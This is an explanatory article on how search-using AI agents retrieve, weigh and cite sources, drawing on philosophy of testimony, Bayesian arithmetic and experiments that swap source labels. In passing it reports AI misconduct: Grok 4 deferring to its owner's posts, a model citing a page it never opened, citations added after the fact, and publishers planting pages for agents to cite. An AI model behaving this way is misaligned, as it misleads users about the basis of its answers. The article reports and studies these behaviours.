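# How search-using AI agents choose which sources to treat as authoritative

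## How a search-using model gets from a question to a cited source

A search agent is a language model that runs its own web searches, reads the results, and uses them to answer a question or take an action. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns from a very large body of writing. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work as search agents when a question seems to need current information. A deep research system is a search agent that runs many searches over minutes or hours and writes a long report with citations.

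A conventional search engine returns a list of links for the reader to choose from. A search agent makes most of that choice itself and returns an answer with a few links attached. It chooses which pages to open, which claim to accept where pages disagree, and which source to name. A source is the person, organisation or site to which a text attributes its information. The agent's choices may reflect how reliable a source is, but they may also reflect authority cues. These are signs of standing, such as a famous brand, a professor's title or a large following, that are not themselves evidence for the claim. A model has a source preference if it tends to pick or believe one source over another when their content is equally good.

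*Agentic-R* (2026), a paper on building search tools for search-using agents, describes the basic cycle. In each turn, the model writes reasoning about what information is still missing, then a query. A retriever, the component that looks things up, returns a set of passages, which are added to the text the model works from in the next turn. The cycle repeats until the model judges that it has enough information and writes the answer.

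Suppose a person with type 2 diabetes asks whether she will have to stay on semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic, for good. Many online sources address this question, including the official label, trial reports, hospital leaflets, the manufacturer's site, online clinics that sell prescriptions, patient forums, and podcasts by well-known doctors.

### Searching

The model usually decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Web search*, the company's models normally decide based on the question, but a developer can force a search, and one older line of search models always searches before replying. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches for news, prices and facts about organisations or products that may have changed, and answers directly where established science is enough. The semaglutide question involves both kinds of information, since the drug's chemistry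 is settled but advice on how long to take it can change. If the model doesn't search, it answers from what it learned in training, and no one sees the names of the sources that shaped the answer.

If the model does search, it has to write a query. *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for users, gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein named CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, send a narrower query about one drug and a conference. With the memory feature on, ChatGPT may also use saved facts about the user. If a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, for example, it may search for vegan ones. In principle, a saved note that a patient likes a particular wellness author could affect a health query in the same way.

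The wording of a query alone can affect which kinds of sources a search returns. "Semaglutide label duration of treatment" leads towards regulators, while "how to get off Ozempic" leads towards clinics and forums. A query can also restrict the search to a single source. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) includes the record of a search in which a model had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. The model issued one query, limited to PayPal's own website.

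The search engine's results depend first on its index, the stored collection of pages that it searches. *Web Search*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a tool that by default uses an index Amazon builds and maintains. ChatGPT relies partly on outside search providers, and a website must admit OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages, to be eligible for its results. A hospital that blocks the crawler is ineligible, however good its advice. Commercial agreements also affect what content is available. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* says that at its launch in 2024 the product also used content that partners supplied directly, and that the company's publisher partners included Reuters, the Associated Press and the Financial Times.

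The search engine also ranks the pages. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results* lists ranking signals including the match between page and query, the expertise of the source, freshness where the topic calls for it, and the searcher's location. Google also checks whether other prominent websites link to a page, which it regards as "generally a good sign that the information is trustworthy". According to its guide for site owners, PageRank, its original method of scoring pages by the links that point to them, is still part of the core ranking, alongside separate systems that raise authoritative pages and lower poor ones. A page's standing among other websites therefore affects its rank before any language model sees the list. Google generally shows no more than two pages from one site among the top results and hides near-duplicates, which limits how much of the list a single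 publisher can fill, but separate sites that each reword the same press release may still all appear.

Developers who build products on the model can overrule much of this. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to as many as 100 sites, or exclude as many. Its own example, which concerns semaglutide, allows PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, although the first list would already exclude those three. With these settings, a search for the patient's question would not return the forum or the podcast. Anthropic accepts only one kind of list per request.

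Developers can choose how much of the work the search engine does and how much the model does. Microsoft's *Web search* offers three designs. In the fastest, the model passes the user's question straight to the search tool and bases its answer on the top-ranked pages, so the engine effectively picks the sources. A slower design lets the model run several searches and decide after each whether to continue. The third, deep research, has the model open and read many pages over several minutes.

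### Reading, weighing and citing

In Amazon's tool, the model first receives only a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page) for each result. The name in the address is therefore a large part of the information the model has when it chooses whether to open the label, the clinic's page or neither. Some designs add another filter before the results reach the model. Claude, for example, can write and run a small program that filters the results, so that only what the program lets through enters the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Such a program could filter by topic or just as easily by site.

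In many products, searching and opening a page are separate actions. OpenAI's tool logs searches, page openings, and searches for a phrase within a page as distinct actions. Amazon's tool fetches a stored copy of the page, and if none exists, the model may tell the user so or use the best information it has. To limit costs, developers can cap the number of searches and the amount of text returned. Anthropic expects a single fact to take one to three searches and a comparison to take ten or more. An agent that stops at the first page with a clear answer favours sources that rank high and are clearly written.

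Suppose the online clinic tells patients they can stop after a year, and the hospital warns that blood sugar usually climbs again once they do. A disagreement like this between two texts is called a knowledge conflict. A conflict can also arise between a text and what the model learned in training, for instance when official advice has changed since. The model computes its next words from everything in the context window at once, including the patient's question, both passages, their dates, the names of the sites, and any instructions from the developer. In an ordinary design, no separate component scores the two pages and chooses between them. The hospital's name is part of the text the model processes, so it can affect the answer, as can the hospital's argument.

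For long reports, more than one agent may choose the sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and assigns them to subagents. Each subagent searches, evaluates the results and sends its findings to the lead agent, which uses them to write the report. If a subagent discards a trial report in favour of a clinic's page, the lead agent may never see that choice.

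The last step is adding citations. Google annotates Gemini's answers with links, using character positions to mark which part of the answer each web address supports. Anthropic's search tool also supplies up to 150 characters of the cited text, enough for a reader to check a date or a dose. In most products the citations arrive with the answer. In Anthropic's research system, an agent separate from the one that wrote the claims goes through the finished report and the collected documents, decides where citations belong, and picks the links.

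### Retrieved, read, believed and cited

Finding a page, reading it, and basing an answer on it are separate steps, and a system can do one without the others. People often wrongly treat a link in an answer as proof of all three.

| Status of a page | What has happened | Who mainly decides | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | Its address came back in the search results | The search engine, within the product's filters | The list of results, where the product exposes it |
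| Read | Its text, beyond the snippet, entered the model's context window | The model, within limits on cost and length | A logged action, in some products |
| Believed | The answer rests on the page's claim, and would change if the page made a different one | The model | Nothing directly; it takes an experiment |
| Cited | The answer names the page beside a claim | The model, or a separate citation agent | The link |

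"Believed" is shorthand here for an effect on the answer, and implies nothing about an inner conviction.

The PayPal search shows that a model can cite a source without opening it. The query returned 18 results. The model opened none of them, replied that Chriss was the chief executive, and cited PayPal's site. But Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, and the cited article was out of date. Walters and colleagues call this kind of case "snippet-only", and use "integrated" for cases where the model cites a page it opened. The distinction is harder to apply to Anthropic's basic tool, which loads every search result into the context window, so the model can read a result without a separate step to open it.

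A cited page can also be accurate and relevant without having influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin." (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer with the help of retrieved documents.) A model has learned that fact in training, so it can write the sentence first, then find a document that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct because the document supports the sentence, even though the document did not produce it. The paper calls this post-rationalisation and counts a citation as faithful only if the answer causally depends on the document. Walters and colleagues instead call a citation unfaithful when the cited page contradicts the answer.

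If the patient sees a link to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) beside the advice on stopping, the model may have based that advice on the label. It may instead have taken the advice from the clinic, or from memory, and cited the FDA as the more respectable source. Some systems also read many pages that they never cite.

### Where a preference for a source comes from

Engineers first pre-train a language model to predict each next word, or part of a word, in an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more likely. In this text, the name of the *New England Journal of Medicine* turns up near phrases such as "a landmark trial found", while a supermarket tabloid's name turns up near jokes about alien abductions. A model has to learn this difference to predict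 such text well, even though nobody enters a reliability score for either publication.

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) propose that models learn the public reputation of brands along with facts about them, and therefore favour information from some sources over others in predictable ways. If so, a model has learned how people write about a source, which often reflects the source's accuracy but also depends on its fame. The model would learn little about a careful regional poison centre that hardly anyone mentions online, and it would still associate a site that changed hands after the training text was collected with its old reputation.

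Further training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In preference training, people or other models pick the better of two answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones picked. Raters cannot check every claim about a diabetes drug. If they tend to prefer answers that name familiar institutions, the model will learn to name them, whether or not they are the best sources. A habit of favouring certain sites could also pass from one model to another through training data. OpenAI built its 2024 search model by training GPT-4o further on synthetic data, some of it derived from the outputs of another OpenAI model.

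A system prompt changes a model's behavior without any training. It is a block of instructions that the developer, or a company building on the developer's model, places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. It can set the assistant's tone, make it search more or less readily, or specify which sources to prefer. Anthropic's engineers, for example, wrote guidance on judging source quality into the prompts of their research agents. Edits take effect with the next conversation, so changing the system prompt is the quickest way to improve or slant a model's choice of sources.

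### Three kinds of deference

Deferring to a source means adopting its view because of who holds it, regardless of the reasons it gives. Some deference is unavoidable, since neither a patient nor a model can rerun a drug trial. Three kinds are of particular concern in search agents because, in each, a source can have the trait that prompts deference without knowing the subject.

A model may defer to prominent people. A celebrated surgeon, a senator or a technology billionaire leaves behind a lot of text, and a model may give that person's opinion on semaglutide more weight than an obscure diabetes specialist's. This may start with the query, if the model searches for that person's views by name.

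A model may also defer to the company that developed it, or to that company's products, partners or owner. The developer can cause this through training, system prompts or agreements with publishers, but it can also happen unintentionally. The best-known case is from 2025, when Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, searched for Musk's posts before answering some contested questions.

The third is deference to popularity, where a claim gains weight because many pages repeat it, many sites link to it or many accounts follow its author. Twenty clinics that copied one another's line about stopping after a year are no better evidence than one clinic. Popularity can also count twice. Links from prominent sites help a well-known page rank higher in the search results, and a model whose training data included the same name thousands of times may then favour that page when choosing what to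 open and what to accept.

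## What theories of testimony and expertise say about choosing sources

In philosophy, testimony is anything a person learns by taking someone else's word for it. Most of what people know about medicine, history or distant countries is testimony, and so is nearly everything a search agent reads. Philosophers have long asked how someone who can't check a claim should choose between people who contradict each other. Their answers provide a standard for judging a search agent's choices.

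The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, framed the problem in a way that many later writers have adopted. A novice hears two apparent experts disagree, has no opinion on the subject firm enough to settle the dispute, and can't become an expert before having to decide whom to believe. The philosopher John Hardwig had earlier concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman replied that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still have reasons to think that the expert's are good, or better than a rival's.

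Some philosophers hold that a person may accept whatever others assert unless something counts against it. That rule doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other, so a novice has to choose between them using what he can find out about them. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

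Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a substantial number of true beliefs about a subject, far more than most people, and the skill to apply them to new questions. A reputational expert is someone widely believed to be an expert, rightly or wrongly. Authority cues are signs of reputation, so they indicate knowledge only as reliably as reputation does.

A language model differs somewhat from Goldman's novice because it has learned a good deal of medicine from its training text. It can therefore sometimes compare a source's claims with what it already knows, as one expert does in judging another. But it is in the novice's position on anything that changed after its training.

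### Five kinds of evidence open to a layperson

Goldman's first kind of evidence is the arguments each side offers. Many statements in an expert's argument are esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true, while others can be checked by anyone. The patient asking about semaglutide can't judge the statistical model in a trial report, but she or a search agent can check that the trial exists and that the figure on the clinic's page matches the one in the report. If one side in a dispute rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, a novice can also infer that the first probably knows more. An agent can look for this pattern by searching for replies and checking whether each page addresses the other's evidence. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth delivery, the spoken counterpart of polished prose on the web, because witnesses can be coached to speak that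 way.

The second kind is agreement from other experts. A search agent can count the pages on each side in seconds, but the count means little until the agent knows how the writers came to agree.

Credentials come third, along with other experts' assessments. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since a university awards a degree when its examiners judge that the student has mastered what they consider the facts and methods of the field. A credential is therefore no more reliable than the judgement of those who grant it. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession had plenty of credentials but much less demonstrated expertise. An agent can look a doctor up in a medical register or on a hospital's staff page, which is much better evidence than "Dr" in a byline.

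The fourth consideration is a source's interests and biases. Goldman reports a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The gap doesn't prove distortion by itself, because companies may choose to fund research on drugs they already expect to do well. Even so, an unfavourable conclusion from a company-funded study deserves more notice than any other conclusion, because it is so rare. An agent can read the funding statement and check whether a site sells the drug it describes. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. If all its researchers overstate their evidence to attract grants, individual disclosures won't reveal it.

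The last kind, track record, may be the novice's best evidence in Goldman's view. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's current answers can still check some past ones, because a claim that only specialists can assess at one time may be checkable by anyone later. In 2001, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson can likewise see whether a repaired machine starts or a treated patient recovers. When a question has thousands of possible answers, repeated success is unlikely to be luck. Experts with a proven record can then vouch for the people they train and for colleagues.

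Goldman notes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's past. A search agent can check a source's record by comparing its dated forecasts with what happened, or by looking for retracted papers. Each check takes extra searches, though, and unless the developer stores the results, the agent has to repeat them in the next conversation. The agent could also misread what it finds. Careful newspapers publish their corrections and careless ones often don't, so an agent that only counted corrections would rate the careful ones lower.

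Goldman calls his conclusion mixed. All five tests require some knowledge of the subject, for instance to judge whether a rebuttal addresses the argument it responds to. A broadly trained model has more such knowledge than most patients, but it will have less on obscure questions because it had little text about them to learn from.

### How much one more source should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, quantifies these judgements. Suppose a reader gives even odds to a yes-or-no claim, such as that blood sugar usually rises again when patients stop the drug, and a source that is right 80% of the time affirms it. The chance that the source would affirm the claim is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Dividing 0.8 by 0.2 gives the likelihood ratio, 4. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives 4 to 1, or a probability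 of 80%.

A second, independent source with the same accuracy multiplies the odds by 4 again, making them 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Here, "independent" means that if the claim is true, the first source's answer doesn't change the probability of the second's, and the same holds if the claim is false. Independent sources can still agree often. The philosopher Zach Barnett points out in *Belief Dependence* that two sources that are each right five times in six must agree at least two thirds of the time, because both are usually right.

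An exact copy of the first source would repeat the source's statement whether or not it was true, so the copy's likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

A source that checks a claim before repeating it falls between a copy and an independent source. Barnett imagines a student, Chad, who copies a classmate's exam answer but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If Chad never changes a correct answer, he is twice as likely to agree with a true answer as with a false one. With a classmate who is right 80% of the time, Chad's agreement raises the probability that the answer is correct from 80% to 89%.

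| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One source, right 80% of the time | 4 | 80% |
| Two such sources, independent | 16 | 94% |
| One such source and an exact copy | 4 | 80% |
| One such source and a checker who catches half its errors | 8 | 89% |
| Three independent 60% sources in favour, one 80% source against | 3.4 ÷ 4 = 0.84 | 46% |
| Four independent 60% sources in favour, one 80% source against | 5.1 ÷ 4 = 1.27 | 56% |

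The last two rows show when a group of weaker sources should outweigh a stronger one. A source that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5. Three such sources have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which is less than the ratio of 4 for a single opposing source that is right 80% of the time. Adding a fourth raises the combined ratio to 5.1.

Suppose twenty clinics, each right 60% of the time, tell patients they can stop after a year, and one hospital that is right 80% of the time disagrees. If the clinics reached their view independently, the probability that they are right is more than 99.8%, even after counting the hospital. If nineteen copied the first, it is 27%. Nobody can supply exact accuracy figures for a hospital or a clinic, but an agent that misjudged the clinics' accuracy by several points would do far less damage than one that missed the copying.

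### When popularity is evidence

Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If the guru is reliable, so is every follower, but their agreement adds no evidence to his word. The same is true of a rumour heard from four people who all got it from one source. Experiments show that language models can also be swayed by such repetition.

Someone who follows only some of another person's opinions may still add no weight to them. Goldman defines a non-discriminating reflector as someone who is just as likely to follow another person's opinion when it is false as when it is true. For example, a website might reprint a random 40% of a news agency's stories. A second opinion adds weight only if it had some chance of avoiding the first one's error, perhaps because its author ran a separate experiment, or started from the first opinion and tested the reasons for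 it.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may assume experts are independent and count how many agree. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often learn from the same third parties. Independence is even less safe to assume on the web, where sites syndicate articles and rewrite press releases.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that wholly dependent opinions add no further evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a survey of the debate in Portuguese, explain his argument with the example of a weather forecaster whose followers repeat her forecasts without checking the sky. If they are sensible people who know her record, their following her is evidence that she is good, because they may be able to judge forecasters well even if they forecast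 badly themselves.

As a made-up example, suppose a listener thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right 50% of the time). Her forecast of a cold day then has a 70% chance of being right. The listener then meets one of her followers, who trusts 80% of good forecasters and 20% of useless ones. The chance that she is good rises to 80%, and the chance that her forecast is right rises to 82%. More followers who judged her separately would raise the second figure further, but never past 90%, because they are only evidence that she is good, and good forecasters are still wrong 10% of the time.

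Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013, on similar grounds, that dependent opinions can add support. As Barnett recounts it, she distinguishes people who copy a source blindly from people who depend on it but judge its reliability and watch for signs of error. She also thinks blind copying adds nothing, but her reason is that a blind copier isn't thinking rationally and so isn't the equal of the person copied.

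Barnett defends the older principle with an invented case about chicken-sexing, the job of telling male chickens from female ones. Millions of people judge the same chicken by its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all say the chicken is male. None copied another and all are rational, yet a listener should be only 90% confident, the same as after hearing one of them. Barnett concludes that the value of agreement depends on whether the listener could have predicted it, so a second opinion adds nothing if the first already makes it certain.

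This test also explains much of what Coady and Lackey noticed. A follower's trust in a forecaster is informative when the listener didn't already know how the follower had judged the forecaster. Once the listener knows that, hearing the follower repeat today's forecast adds nothing. Similarly, a medical society's decision to endorse a guideline is evidence for a search agent, but fifty pages that later quote the guideline add almost none. Something close to the chicken-sexing case occurs when ten copies of one AI model read the same page and agree. Their agreement was largely predictable, so it should count for little more than one reading.

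Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades. In a typical cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose. Once the first few agree, it can be reasonable for the next person to join them even against their own private evidence. From then on, new choices reveal nothing about what the choosers knew, so a large majority may reflect only two or three early decisions. Coady still gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority.

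PageRank, Google's original link-scoring method, is an attempt to turn endorsements into a score. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) describes it through an imaginary web surfer who clicks on links at random. In a common version, the surfer also jumps now and then to a page picked at random, and a page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

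Here N is the number of pages, q stands for each page that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is the chance that the surfer follows a link instead of jumping, often set at 0.85. Since each score depends on others, a computer starts with equal scores and repeats the calculation until they settle. With d at 0.85, a page with a score of 0.001 and ten links passes 0.000085 to each page it links to. A hundred pages with a hundredth of that score and ten links each would together pass the same amount to a page they all linked to.

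Weighting endorsers by their own standing is better than just counting them, but the scores measure what the paper calls "human interest and attention", and people also link to a page to attack it. The formula also doesn't account for whether endorsements are independent. If a hundred bloggers link to a page because they found it at the top of the search results, its score rises as though each had discovered it independently. Link-sellers can also set up sites just to link to a customer. One remedy is to let scores flow only from a small set of pages that human reviewers have vetted.

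Experts can also avoid depending on one another. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén gives the example of a doctor asked for a second opinion. She can set aside her colleague's diagnosis and report only what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if that diagnosis has influenced what she believes. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts who work this way is a more reliable guide to the truth. An agent should therefore give more weight to a review that reanalysed the trial data than to one that summarised earlier reviews.

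### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even after finding the right expert, a layperson has to decide what to do with their own view. Linda Zagzebski gives the best-known strict answer. Under her thesis of preemption, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and "is not simply added to them", as quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Epistemic Authority*. She modelled this on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. The reason must also be independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite.

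In Zagzebski's account, an authority is justified by a person's own careful judgement that believing the authority is more likely to produce a belief that survives later reflection, and a title alone is not enough. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), a reply to reviewers of her book, she describes this conscientious self-reflection as central to the book. She has also argued, in a passage that Dellsén quotes, that people who trust their own faculties must, to be consistent, trust others who are equally careful and well placed.

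The usual argument for replacement is that amateurs who second-guess experts do worse. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time on questions like the patient's, and the patient alone is right 60% of the time. The patient will be right 90% of the time if she always follows the doctor, but only 60% of the time if she prefers her own view whenever they differ.

On the rival view, an authority's belief is strong evidence to be weighed with everything else. With these numbers, weighing never leads the patient to a different answer than replacement does. If her reasons are independent of the doctor's and the two disagree, the odds favour the doctor by 6 to 1, so she sides with him at 86% confidence. If they agree, she is 93% confident. If the doctor has already considered her reasons, they add nothing, and weighing gives the same result as replacement.

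The two views differ when the layperson knows something that the authority missed. A patient may know about an allergy that isn't in her file, or notice that a leaflet gives the dose in grams instead of milligrams. If the authority's word had replaced all her other reasons, she would have no basis for catching the error. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argues that no general policy is right, whether it is always adding an authority's view to one's own reasons or always replacing them with it. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, under which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases, and argues that it doesn't leave people defenseless against predatory authorities, who would exploit their followers' trust.

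Weighing is the safer rule for a search agent. An agent that let a trusted site replace everything else would repeat whatever a hacker posted there and accept stale pages, like the outdated article in the PayPal search. But an agent that weighs sources can rely too heavily on what its model learned in training and reject a correct source that reports later news. How much that training should count depends on how reliable it is on the subject and whether the facts could have changed.

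### Subject, cost of faking, and the developer's own word

A source's reliability depends on the subject. In Dellsén's account, experts have a limited field and must rely on other experts outside it, as laypeople do. A celebrated surgeon might be right 95% of the time about operations, a likelihood ratio of 19, but only 55% of the time about diabetes drugs, a ratio of 1.2. An agent that trusted the surgeon about diabetes drugs because of their general fame would greatly overrate that opinion. Even the ranking of institutions can change with the question. A drug's official label is the best source for its approved dose, but a patient forum may be better for learning which everyday annoyances people complain about.

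Goldman also allows a weaker sense of "expert" for someone who knows the evidence and the leading opinions in a field, even if they aren't right about its main questions. A good medical journalist might qualify. An agent can reasonably use such a source to learn who disagrees with whom, then consult the clinical trials for the answer.

The same arithmetic explains why authority cues become less informative over time. Suppose that half the health pages on some topic are reliable, and that 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the others name a medical reviewer. A page that names one is then 90% likely to be reliable. If unreliable publishers notice that search agents favour such pages, and the share of unreliable pages naming a reviewer rises to 60%, the figure drops to 60%, even though the reliable pages haven't changed. If every unreliable page names one, the figure falls to about 47%, slightly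 worse than picking a page at random. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer on the same problem in court, where a convincing manner becomes a poor guide to expertise because lawyers pay well for witnesses who have it. Language models have made polished prose and tidy reference lists easy to produce, and some publishers plant pages in the hope that search agents will cite them. An entry in a regulator's register, a dated forecast or data that others can reanalyse is much harder to fake.

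A developer's statements about its own model are harder to judge, because the company often knows the most about the model and also has the most at stake. Goldman compares experts with eyewitnesses, whom a juror can test by asking whether they were in a position to see what happened. A developer is an excellent source by that test for its model's price, release date, supported languages and terms of use, because it sets them itself. Customers would also quickly notice a false price.

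An AI developer's statements are much weaker evidence on whether its model is safer than a competitor's, whether a critic is right, or who is to blame in a lawsuit. The company may still know more than anyone else, but it would probably make the flattering statement whether or not it was true. If it would call its model the safest on the market with probability 0.95 when that is true and 0.8 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. An admission of a serious fault is stronger evidence, because a company has little reason to publish a false one. An agent can cite the developer for what it claims and use outside testers' results to check whether the claim is true.

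When the agent runs on that same developer's model, the origin of the model's own knowledge also matters. If the model learned about a product mainly from the maker's announcements, its agreement with the maker's website is not independent confirmation.

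## Experiments that change only the name of the source

A model that favours the *New England Journal of Medicine* over a clinic's blog may be responding to the journal's name or to its better articles. A label swap isolates the effect of the name by keeping the text fixed and changing only the source named beside it. Comparing real pages can't do this, because well-known sources often publish better work.

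In the usual experiment, the experimenter shows a model two texts with the same meaning, labels one with outlet X and the other with outlet Y, and asks the model to choose between them. A single trial is weak evidence that the label affected the choice, because models often favour an option for its position in the list, and even two paraphrases differ in style. The experimenter therefore runs four trials, one for each combination of label assignment and text order. The table shows the choices of three imaginary models.

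| Shown first | Shown second | Model that always picks the first text | Model that always picks text A | Model that always picks outlet X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A, outlet X | Text B, outlet Y | X | X | X |
| Text B, outlet Y | Text A, outlet X | Y | X | X |
| Text A, outlet Y | Text B, outlet X | Y | Y | X |
| Text B, outlet X | Text A, outlet Y | X | Y | X |
| Share of choices for X | | 50% | 50% | 100% |

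Any preference for the first text or for one text's wording cancels out over the four trials, so a consistent departure from 50% must come from the source's name.

### Preferences among news outlets, journals and shops

Khan and colleagues ran this kind of test on twelve models from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Their sources included 60 news outlets (20 left-leaning, 20 right-leaning and 20 centrist) and a second set of 60 outlets from the United States, Europe and China. They also used 50 academic journals and conferences and 70 online shops.

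For the news test, ChatGPT wrote 25 pairs of short articles, each pair on one topic, such as rain cutting short a Macklemore concert in Chicago. For the research test, ChatGPT paraphrased each paper's title and abstract twice, so that no model had to compare human writing with machine writing. In the shopping test, both shops offered the same product at the same price with the same description. The models were prompted to act as an editor choosing an article to publish, a specialist choosing a paper for a university seminar, or a buyer choosing a product.

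The main measure is the preference percentage, the share of a source's comparisons that it wins:

P(i) = Σ w(i,j) / Σ [w(i,j) + w(j,i)]

Here w(i,j) is the number of times the model chose source i over source j, and both sums run over all other sources. Each pair of sources appears equally often, so a model that ignored names would give each source about 50%. The standard deviation of these percentages measures how strong a model's preferences are. It is 0 if the model chooses all sources equally often, and between 29 and 30 if it always follows a fixed ranking.

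| Model | Political news set | Journals and conferences | Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 18.2 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 18.1 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 21.0 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 19.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 21.1 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.6 | 16.2 | 0.0 |

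Larger models generally had stronger preferences. This table pairs larger and smaller models from four of the developers, and the larger model has the wider spread in nine of twelve comparisons. Khan and colleagues suggest that a larger model can learn more about sources' reputations from the same training text. Later training also affects the spread. DeepSeek further trained a Llama 3.1 model on the outputs of its own R1 model, and the result had a spread of only 4.1 on political news, compared with 19.0 for Meta's own assistant, which was built from the same base model.

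The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare two models' rankings. Tau is the number of source pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two models rank three outlets and agree on two of the three pairs, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Where models had strong preferences, their rankings of sources correlated strongly, even between models from different developers. Khan and colleagues think this may be because the models learned from much of the same web text. If so, agreement between different companies' assistants isn't independent confirmation.

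The researchers also looked for a simple cause of the rankings by counting documents in ten public collections of training text that contain both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts didn't explain the rankings. Fox News appeared in many such documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer but ranked high. The origin of the preferences remains unknown, though models may still learn reputations from text, since the counts don't distinguish praise from complaint.

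### Subject, credentials and unfamiliar handles

The same name can help or hurt, depending on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when its name appeared beside health papers, but only 19% when it appeared beside computer vision papers. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. The subject mattered less for news outlets, which mostly cover a wide range of topics.

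This is roughly how a sensible reader would behave, with some odd exceptions. For papers in computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation. Some broad and prestigious journals, such as *Nature Human Behaviour*, ranked high in every field.

In another version, Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials. For journals, they used the H5 index, the largest number H such that H articles from the last five complete years have at least H citations each. Every model favoured journals with a higher H5 index. The models disagreed on follower counts, with some preferring sources with more followers and others preferring sources with fewer.

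The researchers call a preference rational if it favours more followers, greater age or a higher H5 index. That standard is debatable for followers, because a large following is weak evidence of accuracy. The results for age are harder to defend, because models often treated "established in" a given year differently from the equivalent number of "years old", although the two phrases give the same information.

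Whether a model recognised a source also depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% under the address of its X account, hardly more often than an average source. Most models, however, kept their preferences when the handle or address resembled the brand name. An impostor could exploit this by registering a handle close to a trusted outlet's name.

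When names give a model little information, it has to rely on other details. The researchers also gave models real offers from mostly little-known Amazon sellers, using a dataset of 59,375 product snapshots. Llama 3.1 and the larger Qwen model gave more weight to price, while Mistral Nemo gave more weight to customer ratings. Amazon's algorithm for picking the default seller instead heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped.

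### What a choice between equal texts measures

A preference percentage doesn't measure how much weight a model puts on a name. If two texts are equally good, even a very slight preference for one outlet can decide every trial. A model that chose a journal 96% of the time might switch as soon as the rival paper was a little better, or might stick with the journal however poor its paper was. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter would have to make the preferred source's text gradually worse and record when the model switches.

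Relying on the source is also easiest to justify when the texts are identical. A patient who finds the same advice on semaglutide in a hospital leaflet and on an online clinic's page has good reason to cite the hospital, because it is more likely to have checked the advice. Preferring a source does harm when the preference overrides better evidence or is based on fame instead of reliability.

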